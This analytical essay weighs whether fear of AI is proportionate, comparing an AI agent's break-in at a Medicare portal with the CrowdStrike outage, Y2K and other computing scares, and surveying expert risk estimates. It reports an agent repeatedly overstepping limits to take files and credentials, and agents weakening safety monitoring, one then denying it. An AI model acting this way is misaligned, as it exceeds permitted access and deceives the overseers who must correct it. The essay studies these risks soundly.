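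NetChoice's *New Poll* (2024), from late August, reports that 62% of likely American voters said the outage had made them more concerned about government computer systems. BetaNews' *UK public worried about over reliance on IT following CrowdStrike problems* (2024) reports that more than 78% of 2,000 British adults surveyed worried about how heavily organisations rely on IT systems and software providers. An industry lobby group paid for the American poll, and the organisers of a cybersecurity trade show paid for the British one. Asking people whether a well-known failure has made them more concerned also invites them to agree.

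That British figure is higher than the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac in 2026 that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. The two questions are too different for these percentages to show whether people fear software suppliers more than extinction.

Nobody seems to have asked people the same question about computer failures before the outage, just after it and months later, so we don't know how long the alarm lasted. The headline *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) shows how dramatic the early coverage could be. Within days, much of the attention had moved to blame. Fortune (2024) criticised CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, for not apologising in his first statement, and reported that leaders in the US House of Representatives wanted him to testify. Mark's article at the end of July was about the damage to Delta's reputation. This looks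 more like anger at particular companies than a new fear of computers, but the evidence is limited.

The evidence is also thin for the Medicare incident, since no known poll separately measures the public's reaction to it. It is therefore plausible but unproven that AI incidents cause more alarm. The best support is that pollsters regularly ask whether AI might end humanity and many people say they are worried, whereas few would take the same question about faulty updates seriously.

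### The two events side by side

| | CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | Medicare portal incident, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | About 8.5 million computers crashed; estimated losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone | The agent took internal files and login credentials; no evidence that it reached patient records |
| Time to detection | 78 minutes at most | About 54 days at most |
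| Time to a public explanation | Five days for a detailed account, 18 for the full analysis | 97 days for the announcement, with a fuller account from OpenAI within another week |
| Could the company state the cause exactly? | Yes, down to the instruction that failed | Only in part; a log can show what the agent did, but not fully why |
| Was the fix known? | Yes | Partly; OpenAI could block internet access, but nobody can guarantee that a model will not overstep |
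| Did the system seem to act by itself? | No | Yes |
| How bad could a repeat be? | Very costly and possibly deadly, but probably repairable | Anything from trivial to catastrophic, depending on the agent and what it can reach |

### Which differences could explain greater alarm

Outsiders could check much of CrowdStrike's explanation. Microsoft examined crash reports, found the sensor failing at the same instruction, and published its method so that customers with their own crash files could repeat the analysis using free tools. Microsoft did not trace the crash to the contents of the update, so the account of the 20 values and 21 fields comes mainly from CrowdStrike. By contrast, OpenAI's log was unpublished, so people largely had to rely on the company's word.

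Knowing the exact cause of a failure may comfort people more than it should. CrowdStrike says this failure is "now incapable of recurring", which is believable, but a different bug could still cause another outage. The ACM called future incidents almost a certainty. Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, had been chief technology officer at McAfee, another security company, when it knocked out computers around the world in 2010. The better reason for comfort is that engineers know how to limit the damage from bugs they haven't found, for example by releasing updates in stages. Blocking an AI agent's internet access limits damage in a similar way, but it reduces usefulness more than staging updates does.

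The agent's apparent initiative is a more reasonable source of alarm. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers, but it had no means of trying another method on those that survived. The Medicare agent tried several techniques to get its data. An agent's failures are harder to contain because a barrier that stops its first attempt may not stop later ones.

The outage was also easier to see, which in Slovic's terms made it a weaker signal of worse to come. Airport screens failed, staff repaired them, and passengers could tell when the problem was over. Nobody outside OpenAI could see the Medicare incident begin or end, and its late discovery suggested there might be others.

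Perhaps the CrowdStrike outage should have caused more alarm. An attacker who took control of a security company's update system could send out a file that erased disks instead of crashing computers, and restarting in safe mode would not restore the data. If few people recognized that risk, part of the difference in alarm between the outage and AI incidents comes from too little concern about ordinary software rather than too much about AI.

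### Whether the comparison is fair

One objection is that people who fear AI are mostly thinking about future systems, so the small harm done by an agent in 2026 is irrelevant. This is right about fears of extinction, since people who worry that a much more capable AI could escape control don't claim that the Medicare agent nearly did. The objection is less convincing for fears of job losses, scams or hacking, which concern systems that already exist.

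The objection that the Medicare incident's small harm does not show that future AI is safe also implies that the break-in alone does not show that future AI will be catastrophic. Anyone who treats the break-in as a warning has to explain why more capable systems would still behave this way and why developers would fail to contain that behaviour.

A fairer comparison is between future outages and future AI incidents. Suppose an outage like CrowdStrike's happens once every ten years and costs $5.4 billion, an average of $540 million a year. Amodei feared that a group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An event costing $300 billion would produce the same average loss if its yearly probability were 0.18%, or about 1 in 556. Counting the outage's losses outside the Fortune 500 would raise that probability, and counting deaths could raise or lower it.

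Someone who thinks the chance of such an AI disaster is 1 in 50 can therefore worry more about agents than about outages without contradiction, despite the record so far. If they thought the chance was 1 in 10,000, they would need a reason beyond average financial losses. We can't tell from either event which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

A possible reply to the objection is that both events expose a present-day problem, the dependence of many organisations on a few technology companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) attributes the global disruption to the widespread use of both Microsoft's and CrowdStrike's products. Nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers. Each had a good reason to buy protection, but their shared reliance on one supplier created a single point of failure. Parametrix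 found that software companies, which mostly run their cloud servers on Linux instead of Windows, suffered much less than airlines.

This reply does not fit the Medicare incident well. OpenAI's agent could enter Services Australia's portal whether or not the agency was an OpenAI customer, and switching to another AI supplier would not have kept the agent out. The agency depended on OpenAI mainly for information about what had happened.

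Dependence would matter more if a widely used AI model went wrong. Agents that run on the same model share the same weights, so an update that introduced bad behaviour could affect all of them at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed many computers at once. Organisations that had replaced staff with those agents might also struggle to switch them off.

A closer parallel between the outage and AI incidents is the access that people give to software. A security tool needs deep access to Windows to catch sophisticated attacks, and an AI agent needs access to accounts, files or websites to do useful work. In both cases, the access that makes the software useful also determines how much damage it can do. After the outage, Microsoft began exploring ways for security tools to do more of their work outside the kernel, according to Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft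 Mulls New Windows Security Tools* (2024). CrowdStrike supported the aim but said much work remained before a robust security product could work without any kernel access.

CrowdStrike's other main remedy, releasing updates in stages, would help less with agents. The faulty file crashed computers so reliably that a small trial would have exposed it almost immediately. But if a new model caused a serious intrusion once in every ten million tasks, a trial of 100,000 tasks would have only about a 1% chance of producing one, and somebody would still have to notice it.

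## What earlier computing scares show about fear and harm

The CrowdStrike outage caused great harm with little fear beforehand. Three older cases combined fear and harm differently. The Morris worm of 1988 did no lasting damage but worried specialists more once they understood it. AT&T's telephone network failed by accident in 1990, but some investigators blamed hackers. The millennium bug frightened people for years and then did little visible harm, and people still disagree about why.

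### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers over the internet, which then linked mainly universities, laboratories and military sites. According to the appeals court in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show that security was weak and designed the program to use little of each machine's computing time.

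Morris knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down, so he had each new copy check whether the machine already had one and normally stop if it did. An administrator could have kept the program out by faking the sign that a copy was already there, so Morris had one copy in seven continue regardless. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. If every machine within reach already had a copy, and each copy tried one machine a minute, the number of copies would grow by a seventh every minute and double about every five minutes. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the program, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

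GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, estimated that the worm had infected up to 6,000 computers. The programmer Paul Graham, who says he was present when people came up with that figure, recalled in *The Submarine* (2005) that somebody had guessed both that there were 60,000 computers on the internet and that the worm had infected a tenth of them.

When the Morris worm spread in 1988, most of the public had never used the internet and knew about the worm only from the news. Specialists captured copies, worked out how it spread, and removed it from most sites within two days. It had wasted a lot of time but done no permanent damage. Knowing the cause did not reassure the specialists, because GAO found that a few changes could have made the worm far more destructive. No known poll measured whether the public became more or less worried.

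The worm also led to new institutions. GAO's testimony to Congress, *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989), listed the lack of a central point for security among the weaknesses that helped the worm spread. Within weeks of the incident, the Pentagon's research agency funded a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, where administrators could report attacks and get help. In 1990, several such teams formed an international forum to share information. These responses were useful even though nobody knew how many machines the worm had infected.

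### The telephone failure of 1990

At 2.25pm on Monday 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance network began to fail. About half of its calls did not go through, and *All Circuits are Busy Now*, an account of the failure, reports that over 50 million calls were blocked in nine hours.

The cause was one misplaced instruction. In December AT&T had loaded new software into all 114 of its switches, the large computers that route calls. It was written in the programming language C, where the instruction "break" makes the computer leave a block of code early. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, a note on software testing, explains that the programmer thought "break" applied to a small "if" block. In C it applies to the larger block around it, so the computer skipped steps it needed.

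The mistake caused errors only when two messages from another switch arrived very close together. A switch in New York had a minor fault, reset itself and began sending calls again. Neighbouring switches received its messages too close together, ran the faulty code, and reset themselves to clear the resulting errors. When they recovered, they sent out their own backlogs of calls, which set off the same fault in other switches. Backup switches could not contain the problem because they ran the same software.

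Callers knew only that they couldn't get through. AT&T's engineers restored the network that night, and the next day the company announced that it had traced the failure to a single program (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*).

Some investigators suspected hackers anyway. Bruce Sterling's *The Hacker Crackdown* (1992), a history of the 1990 police action against hackers, describes how the crash fed fears that they could bring down the telephone system. On 24 January, eight days after AT&T had blamed its own software, US Secret Service agents searched the homes of several young hackers in New York and accused one of them of causing the crash. Hackers would have come easily to mind, since a jury had convicted Morris two days earlier. The suspicion had some basis, because hackers did break into telephone companies' computers, but the agents mistook a group capable of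 causing trouble for the cause of this crash.

Finding the cause did not end the wider alarm either. *Ghost in The Machine* (1990), in *Time* magazine's 29 January issue, treated the breakdown as a sign of how vulnerable complex computer systems were everywhere. This was a reasonable conclusion to draw from a software error, and blaming hackers would have obscured it. Again, there seems to be no poll showing how long the public stayed worried.

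### How two missing digits could stop a computer

From the 1960s, programmers often stored years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. Thomas (2017) explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that this was sensible when storage was expensive, and that few programmers expected their code to last until 2000. He had led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the problem, so he knew it well but also had a professional stake in its importance.

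The fault appears when a program compares dates on either side of 2000. To find the age of someone born in 1965, the program would calculate 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. Similar mistakes had already occurred. In 1992 Mary Bandar, who was 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a record gave her year of birth as 88.

Programmers could fix the Year 2000 bug by expanding every year to four digits. A cheaper repair, called windowing, made a program read, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Neither repair was hard to understand, but a large bank had millions of lines of code to check, and many unrelated systems could fail on the same day. At first, nobody knew how many of the billions of chips inside lifts, power stations and medical devices relied on the date.

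The consequences were therefore much harder to predict than the fault. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Anderson (1999), a computer scientist at Cambridge University, writes in *The Millennium Bug* that in July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at about 5%, and the chance of no measurable economic damage at 20%. In 1996 he had bought a secluded house with a well, partly because of the possibility of chaos.

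Technical knowledge did not protect people from exaggerated fear of Y2K. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview from the Office of International Information Programs, White House Y2K coordinator John Koskinen recalled that many of the doomsayers were programmers. They knew that large software projects usually finish late, and some concluded that the world could not make the repairs in time, a fear the deficit model does not explain.

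### Why worry fell before the date arrived

Public worry about the bug fell sharply during 1999, before anyone knew what would happen. The figures below come from Gallup (1999).

| Share of American adults | December 1998 | March 1999 | August 1999 | December 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen or heard a great deal about the bug | 39% | 56% | 64% | 67% |
| Expected major problems | 34% | 21% | 11% | 7% |
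| Thought banking or accounting systems were likely to fail | 63% | 55% | 48% | 34% |
| Had stockpiled food and water or planned to | 26% | 39% | 36% | 42% |

People became less worried about Y2K as they heard more about it, but they hadn't necessarily learned how the fault worked. They may have been responding sensibly to better news. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) recorded that experts had expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail, but that tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001%. Repairs were also nearing completion.

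The kind of information people received seems to have mattered. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices, concluded that details of which systems were ready had maintained public confidence, while bland assurances had not. This was the campaign organisers' own judgement rather than an experimental result. Anderson found journalists much more interested in his early warnings than in his later reassurance, so worry fell despite some bias towards bad news.

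Stockpiling rose while worry fell, perhaps because even someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely can buy extra tins of food and eat them later. The question also prompted people by naming the precaution. In December 1999, when Gallup asked other respondents to describe their plans in their own words, only 20% mentioned food.

### What it cost and what failed

The Senate committee's report gives a US government estimate of about $100 billion for American spending. Worldwide estimates run from Koskinen's $200 billion to $500 billion or more, and all of them are rough.

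The committee found reports of hundreds of computer problems after 1 January 2000, but no serious disruption. One American video shop charged a customer $91,250 for a film that its records showed as 100 years overdue. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

The worst failure on Thomas's list was much harder to see. A computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some were at high risk, but their hospital told them they needed no further tests. The error came to light only after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition, so the absence of obvious failures on New Year's Day did not prove that every system had worked.

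The real number of failures was probably higher than reported, because companies and governments had little reason to publicise them. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had described incidents in many of them.

### Whether the repairs prevented a disaster

The uneventful date change could not show whether repairs had prevented a disaster or there had never been any danger, because the result would have looked the same either way. Better evidence comes from unrepaired systems and from tests in which engineers set a computer's clock forward.

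Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, makes the main case that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. He is an Australian economist who was already sceptical before 2000. He points out that Italy started late, Eastern Europe did almost nothing and many small businesses made no preparations, yet none of them suffered serious disruption. He argues that most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, except where a failure would be critical.

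Quiggin also thinks the evidence was good enough by mid-1999. Gartner, a consultancy, had expected about 35% of failures to occur in 1999, when many organisations began using dates in 2000. Quiggin knew of no critical ones, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. This is a sensible use of early evidence, but it does not rule out a few critical failures. By the usual 95% standard, a year with none is consistent with an average of three a year, if failures happen independently. Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six from 2000 onwards.

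Evidence from countries that spent little on Y2K is less decisive than it first appears. Koskinen argued that many of them relied on older equipment without digital controls. Quiggin replies that this is absurd for Italy, which had plenty of computers. But Thomas cites figures that put Italy's 1999 spending at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States, so Italy is not really an example of a country that did nothing. Bulgaria is a better test. It spent $2 to Sweden's $318 on the International Y2K Cooperation Center's index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems.

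Late starters also benefited from other people's work. The cost of repairing a line of code fell from $1 to $2 in 1996 to a few cents, as programmers developed better tools. Early tests had shown that lifts, for example, were safe, and suppliers had already corrected much of their software. This supports waiting only if somebody else is doing the work. It doesn't answer Quiggin's question of why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, could not have waited too.

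Tests that set computer clocks forward showed that the fault was real. When a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. A similar test at a Chrysler factory disabled the security system, and nobody could get in or out. But dangerous faults could be rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, and that 4% of those 83, or about three, had a problem.

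When Anderson surveyed Cambridge University, he found some equipment that needed replacing, but no bug that would have had a serious effect if the university had ignored it until January 2000. He judged most of the university's effort wasted, but noted that manufacturers had supplied corrections for its most expensive machines.

Most likely, large banks and other organisations with complicated systems needed the Y2K repairs, while the fear of a general collapse was exaggerated and many smaller organisations did too much. Nobody can say how much of the money went on necessary repairs, partly because governments never properly evaluated the spending. Quiggin, looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind. The public seems to remember mainly the outcome. In a later YouGov poll of Americans aged 30 and over, 52% said the bug had caused no disruption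 and 4% said it had caused major disruption.

Managers had little reason to find out how much repair was enough. Someone who recommended a full repair programme could take credit if nothing went wrong, while someone who recommended waiting risked blame for any failure. Organisations could have produced better evidence by publishing the results of clock tests and by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired, which would have shown what the repairs were preventing.

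### Where the cases fail as guides to AI

The millennium bug had a known cause, a fixed date and a repair that engineers could test. AI has no date like 1 January 2000, after which people could see that the main danger had passed. Companies also cannot publish a list of models they have fully repaired, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will not overstep its limits. The fall in worry about the bug during 1999 is therefore weak evidence that fear of AI will fade as people hear more about it.

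Warnings about AI are also hard to judge after successful prevention. If companies improve their safeguards and no catastrophe follows, they can claim success and their critics can say the danger was invented. The closest equivalent to a clock test is to run a model without safeguards in a sealed environment. This can reveal a danger, but a test in which nothing happens is less informative, because the model may behave differently with real tools and an unfamiliar task. Comparing countries would also help less, since an agent can break into a website in a country whose government has never used it.

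Of the three, the Morris worm is the closest to an AI agent that oversteps. It spread through strangers' computers because of a rule that served its author's purpose badly. But its methods were fixed, so specialists who had read the code knew exactly what to block, whereas an agent's next step is much harder to predict.

None of the three cases ended in catastrophe, so they cannot show how often frightening predictions about technology come true. Including asbestos would give a different impression, because doctors warned about it decades before most countries banned it and it went on to kill very large numbers of people.

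## Whether fear that exceeds understanding also exceeds the danger

Past computing scares cannot show whether people fear AI too much, so critics of that fear often point to public ignorance instead. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) suggest in *Are the robots taking over?* that a lack of education about AI is one of the greatest drivers of concern about existential risk. They may be right about the cause, but people who know little about AI can still fear it only as much as the danger warrants.

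### The argument in premises

The full argument from ignorance to excessive fear needs at least four premises:

1. Most people who fear advanced AI do not understand how it works.
2. People who understand how it works are less afraid of it.
3. Their understanding makes them less afraid, not their interests or temperament.
4. Knowing how AI works is what a person needs in order to judge how dangerous it is.
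5. Therefore, most people who fear advanced AI fear it more than the danger warrants.

Public ignorance about AI is well documented, but by itself it shows only that people's fear is an unreliable guide to the danger. To conclude that the fear is too high, critics also need to show that informed people are less afraid and have good reasons to be.

### Experts are more hopeful about everyday AI

Surveys find that experts are more positive about AI than the public. A 2025 Pew report compared more than 5,000 US adults with about 1,000 experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a study of public and practitioner opinion, describes the experts as US residents who had published on AI. The experts were much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medical care, the economy and education. On Pew's usual question about AI in daily life, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were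 more concerned than excited.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 researchers. The survey defined a researcher as anyone who had posted a paper in one of four AI-related categories of an online archive since 2020, including people who only apply AI in other sciences. Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers saw no way for AI to improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

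But when asked about harms, researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The experts' optimism therefore seems to come largely from expecting more benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public.

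A German comparison supports the critics better. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, describes how Brauner's team asked 119 academic experts, as well as the public, to judge its 71 prospects for AI. The experts saw less risk overall and considered outcomes such as machines destroying humanity highly unlikely. They also gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks when judging a prospect. But the survey dates from early 2023, before AI agents could do much.

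Most comparisons of this kind ask about benefits, jobs or daily life, and few ask how likely extinction is. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. Most of the researchers were therefore more worried about other problems, but the question didn't measure how likely they thought extinction was. Someone could put the chance at 10% and still worry most about misinformation.

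### What researchers say about extinction

Researchers' probability estimates are less reassuring. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Since half of them answered 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

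These numbers are not precise. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group the same question but limited it to one cause, humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording probably affected the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people who already expect doom. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they can predict the future and hides how uncertain they are.

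Forecasting studies try to improve on this by including superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. Hilliard and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI much lower than AI experts did. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller study that brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger.

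| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI this century | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI this century | 0.38% |
| Concerned group in the adversarial study | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
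| Sceptical group in the adversarial study | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

A 3% chance that everybody dies is hard to call a low threat, though Hilliard and colleagues interpret the tournament's figures that way. The quarter of American voters who think extinction is likely are probably more pessimistic than most researchers. But the many people who told Quinnipiac they were only "somewhat concerned" about human survival hold a view consistent with that of a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5%.

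Some specialists are much more worried than the median. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported the departing researcher Jacob Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. According to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models is low. The higher estimate was about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improve their own successors. GDN Online notes that Hubinger did not say how such a system would kill everyone.

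Hubinger's two judgements are compatible because they concern different systems. The 10% figure is a personal estimate by someone who chose to work on AI safety, not a finding by Anthropic, though Hubinger knows more about the company's unreleased research than outsiders do.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI lab can use a figure like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as a safety alarm. Few people would board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. Hubinger's number isn't like a crash rate calculated from thousands of flights, but people still have reason to worry if they don't know whether a technology will kill everyone.

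Specialists in AI risk also think lesser catastrophes could happen soon. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 of them in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The specialists gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new safeguards were added. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and losses of that size fall far short of extinction. The participants rated only the risks they knew well, and people already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Saeri and colleagues warn that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

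### Why researchers disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning. They held two broad outlooks, with some seeing AI as a tool that people can control and switch off and others seeing advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. The agent view was more common among people who knew ideas from AI safety research, such as "instrumental convergence", the prediction that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Yet 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

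These results challenge the premise that understanding AI makes people less afraid of it. The most concerned participants knew more about safety arguments but slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so whether concern rises or falls with understanding depends on what counts as understanding AI. People with technical skill don't necessarily know the arguments about future systems, and those arguments may be wrong however well someone knows them.

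Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Only about one in ten people invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The short passages Field gave participants to read barely changed their views.

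Discussion also did little to bring the adversarial study's two groups closer on the risk by 2100. Their estimates for the next thousand years were more similar, with the sceptics seeing a 30% chance of AI having severe negative effects on humanity and the concerned group a 40% chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger might come.

Small disagreements about each step towards disaster can also multiply into large disagreements about the overall risk. Suppose extinction requires that people build AI far more capable than themselves, that it has harmful goals, that it escapes control, and that it then kills everyone. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 41%. With 50% for each step the result is 6%, and with 20% it is 0.16%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four component probabilities in a similar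 way and calls its numbers rough guesses. The method can understate the danger, because every extra step lowers the result and the list may leave out other routes to disaster.

Agreement among estimates can also mislead. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the researchers' survey question. The middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human experts gave. But the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so their answers are far from independent.

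Researchers' views are also changing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact. Surveys from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what specialists think now. A greater impact could mean greater benefits as well as greater danger.

### How far developers can explain their models

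Specialists know how a model is trained and how it produces text, but they often cannot explain why it did a particular thing. Interpretability researchers try to explain this by working out what a model's internal computations represent. Much of their work concerns neurons, small units that each compute a number from the numbers they receive.

Results from 2026 suggest that neurons in language models are easier to understand than many researchers had thought. The standard view had been that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that a neuron rarely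 contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

This is progress, but knowing what the parts do is not enough to explain an action. If a decision depended on 20 neurons, and each independently had a 90% chance of having a clear job, all 20 would be clear only about 12% of the time. Even then, researchers would have to work out how the neurons combined to produce the decision. Explaining one action also does not show what the model will do with different tools and a new task.

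In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. It lacked one even though it had the model's weights and logs, which the public does not have.

Some researchers share the public's unease about the "black box" problem, and about 4% of those O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named it as their greatest worry. On average, though, the surveyed researchers cared less than the British public about whether an AI system can explain its decisions.

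People can sometimes use a technology safely without fully understanding it. Doctors have given general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still cannot fully explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness. They rely on long experience with the same drugs, which they give at known doses to patients they monitor. AI developers also test their systems, but they replace their models every few months and give them new tools, so experience with earlier systems is less useful. The argument from ignorance rests on the assumption that understanding how AI works is enough to judge the danger, but even specialists lack the understanding they would need to judge future systems.

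### The case that the danger is smaller

A good case against extreme fear does not depend on the public's ignorance. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of societal change will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI.

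In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without becoming a separate species. They argue that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. If AI does spread slowly in such fields, hospitals and power companies will have time to find problems before they let AI make important decisions.

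Kapoor and colleagues also question how soon AI will drive its own development. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended tasks. Software can check a proof or test a program, but judging whether a research question was worth asking is hard to automate. In their own tests, advanced AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers rejected. They still take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to repeat the tests with better models. If the gap persists, the process that worries Hubinger should take longer and give people more chances to intervene.

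The record of agent incidents fits this more modest view. The known break-ins did limited direct harm and had ordinary explanations, such as an old website, a misconfigured test, missing alarms and a model trained to finish its task. Someone who looked only at this record could reasonably expect a long series of damaging security problems rather than the end of humanity.

However, slow adoption does not delay every kind of harm. A hospital can wait before using an AI doctor, but it cannot prevent someone else's AI agent from attacking its computers. Slow adoption may even make such attacks worse if the hospital is equally slow to replace old systems. Kapoor and colleagues recognise this problem and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from such harm, the most neglected defence. Their view therefore supports concern about badly protected institutions more than it supports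 calm.

The mild record also does little to show whether their forecast or Hubinger's is right, because both are compatible with limited harm so far. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate of catastrophe from future AI, and thinks a record this mild would have had a 95% chance of occurring if catastrophe were coming and a 99% chance if it were not. Their estimate should fall only to about 9.6%.

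### An expected-loss example

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million deaths. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 12 million in a decade. By this calculation, AI deserves more concern than road crashes, even though nobody is known to have died in the agent break-ins. The expected losses would be equal if the chance of extinction were 0.15%.

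The answer depends almost entirely on the probability. The table assumes that the tournament's risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100.

| Chance of extinction from AI in ten years | Source of the number | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hubinger's minimum | 800 million |
| 1% | The example above | 80 million |
| 0.4% | Tournament experts | 32 million |
| 0.05% | Superforecasters | 4 million |
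| 0.0001% | An extreme sceptic, for comparison | 8,000 |

AI looks worse than road crashes on the tournament experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. The comparison can also reverse with a small change in what the probability refers to. *The basic argument for AI safety* says that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent attention. The chance of extinction would be lower than 1%, because humanity might survive the technology. If the technology had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction would be 0.1% and the expected loss 8 million lives, fewer than the deaths on the roads.

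Saeri and colleagues note that multiplying likelihood by impact is standard practice in risk management. Critics object to doing this for extinction from AI because nobody knows the likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no tested theory from which to calculate the risk. Insurers can price fire cover because many houses have burned down, but an estimate of the chance of extinction from AI mostly reflects how worried the forecaster is, and multiplying it by 8 billion makes it look more scientific than it is.

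Philosophers raise another objection, known as Pascal's mugging. If a large enough harm can make up for any tiny probability, a stranger could demand money by threatening an absurdly large catastrophe, and the calculation would favour paying. This is a good reason to ignore one-in-a-billion stories without evidence, but it is less convincing against a probability of several per cent that many researchers in the field accept.

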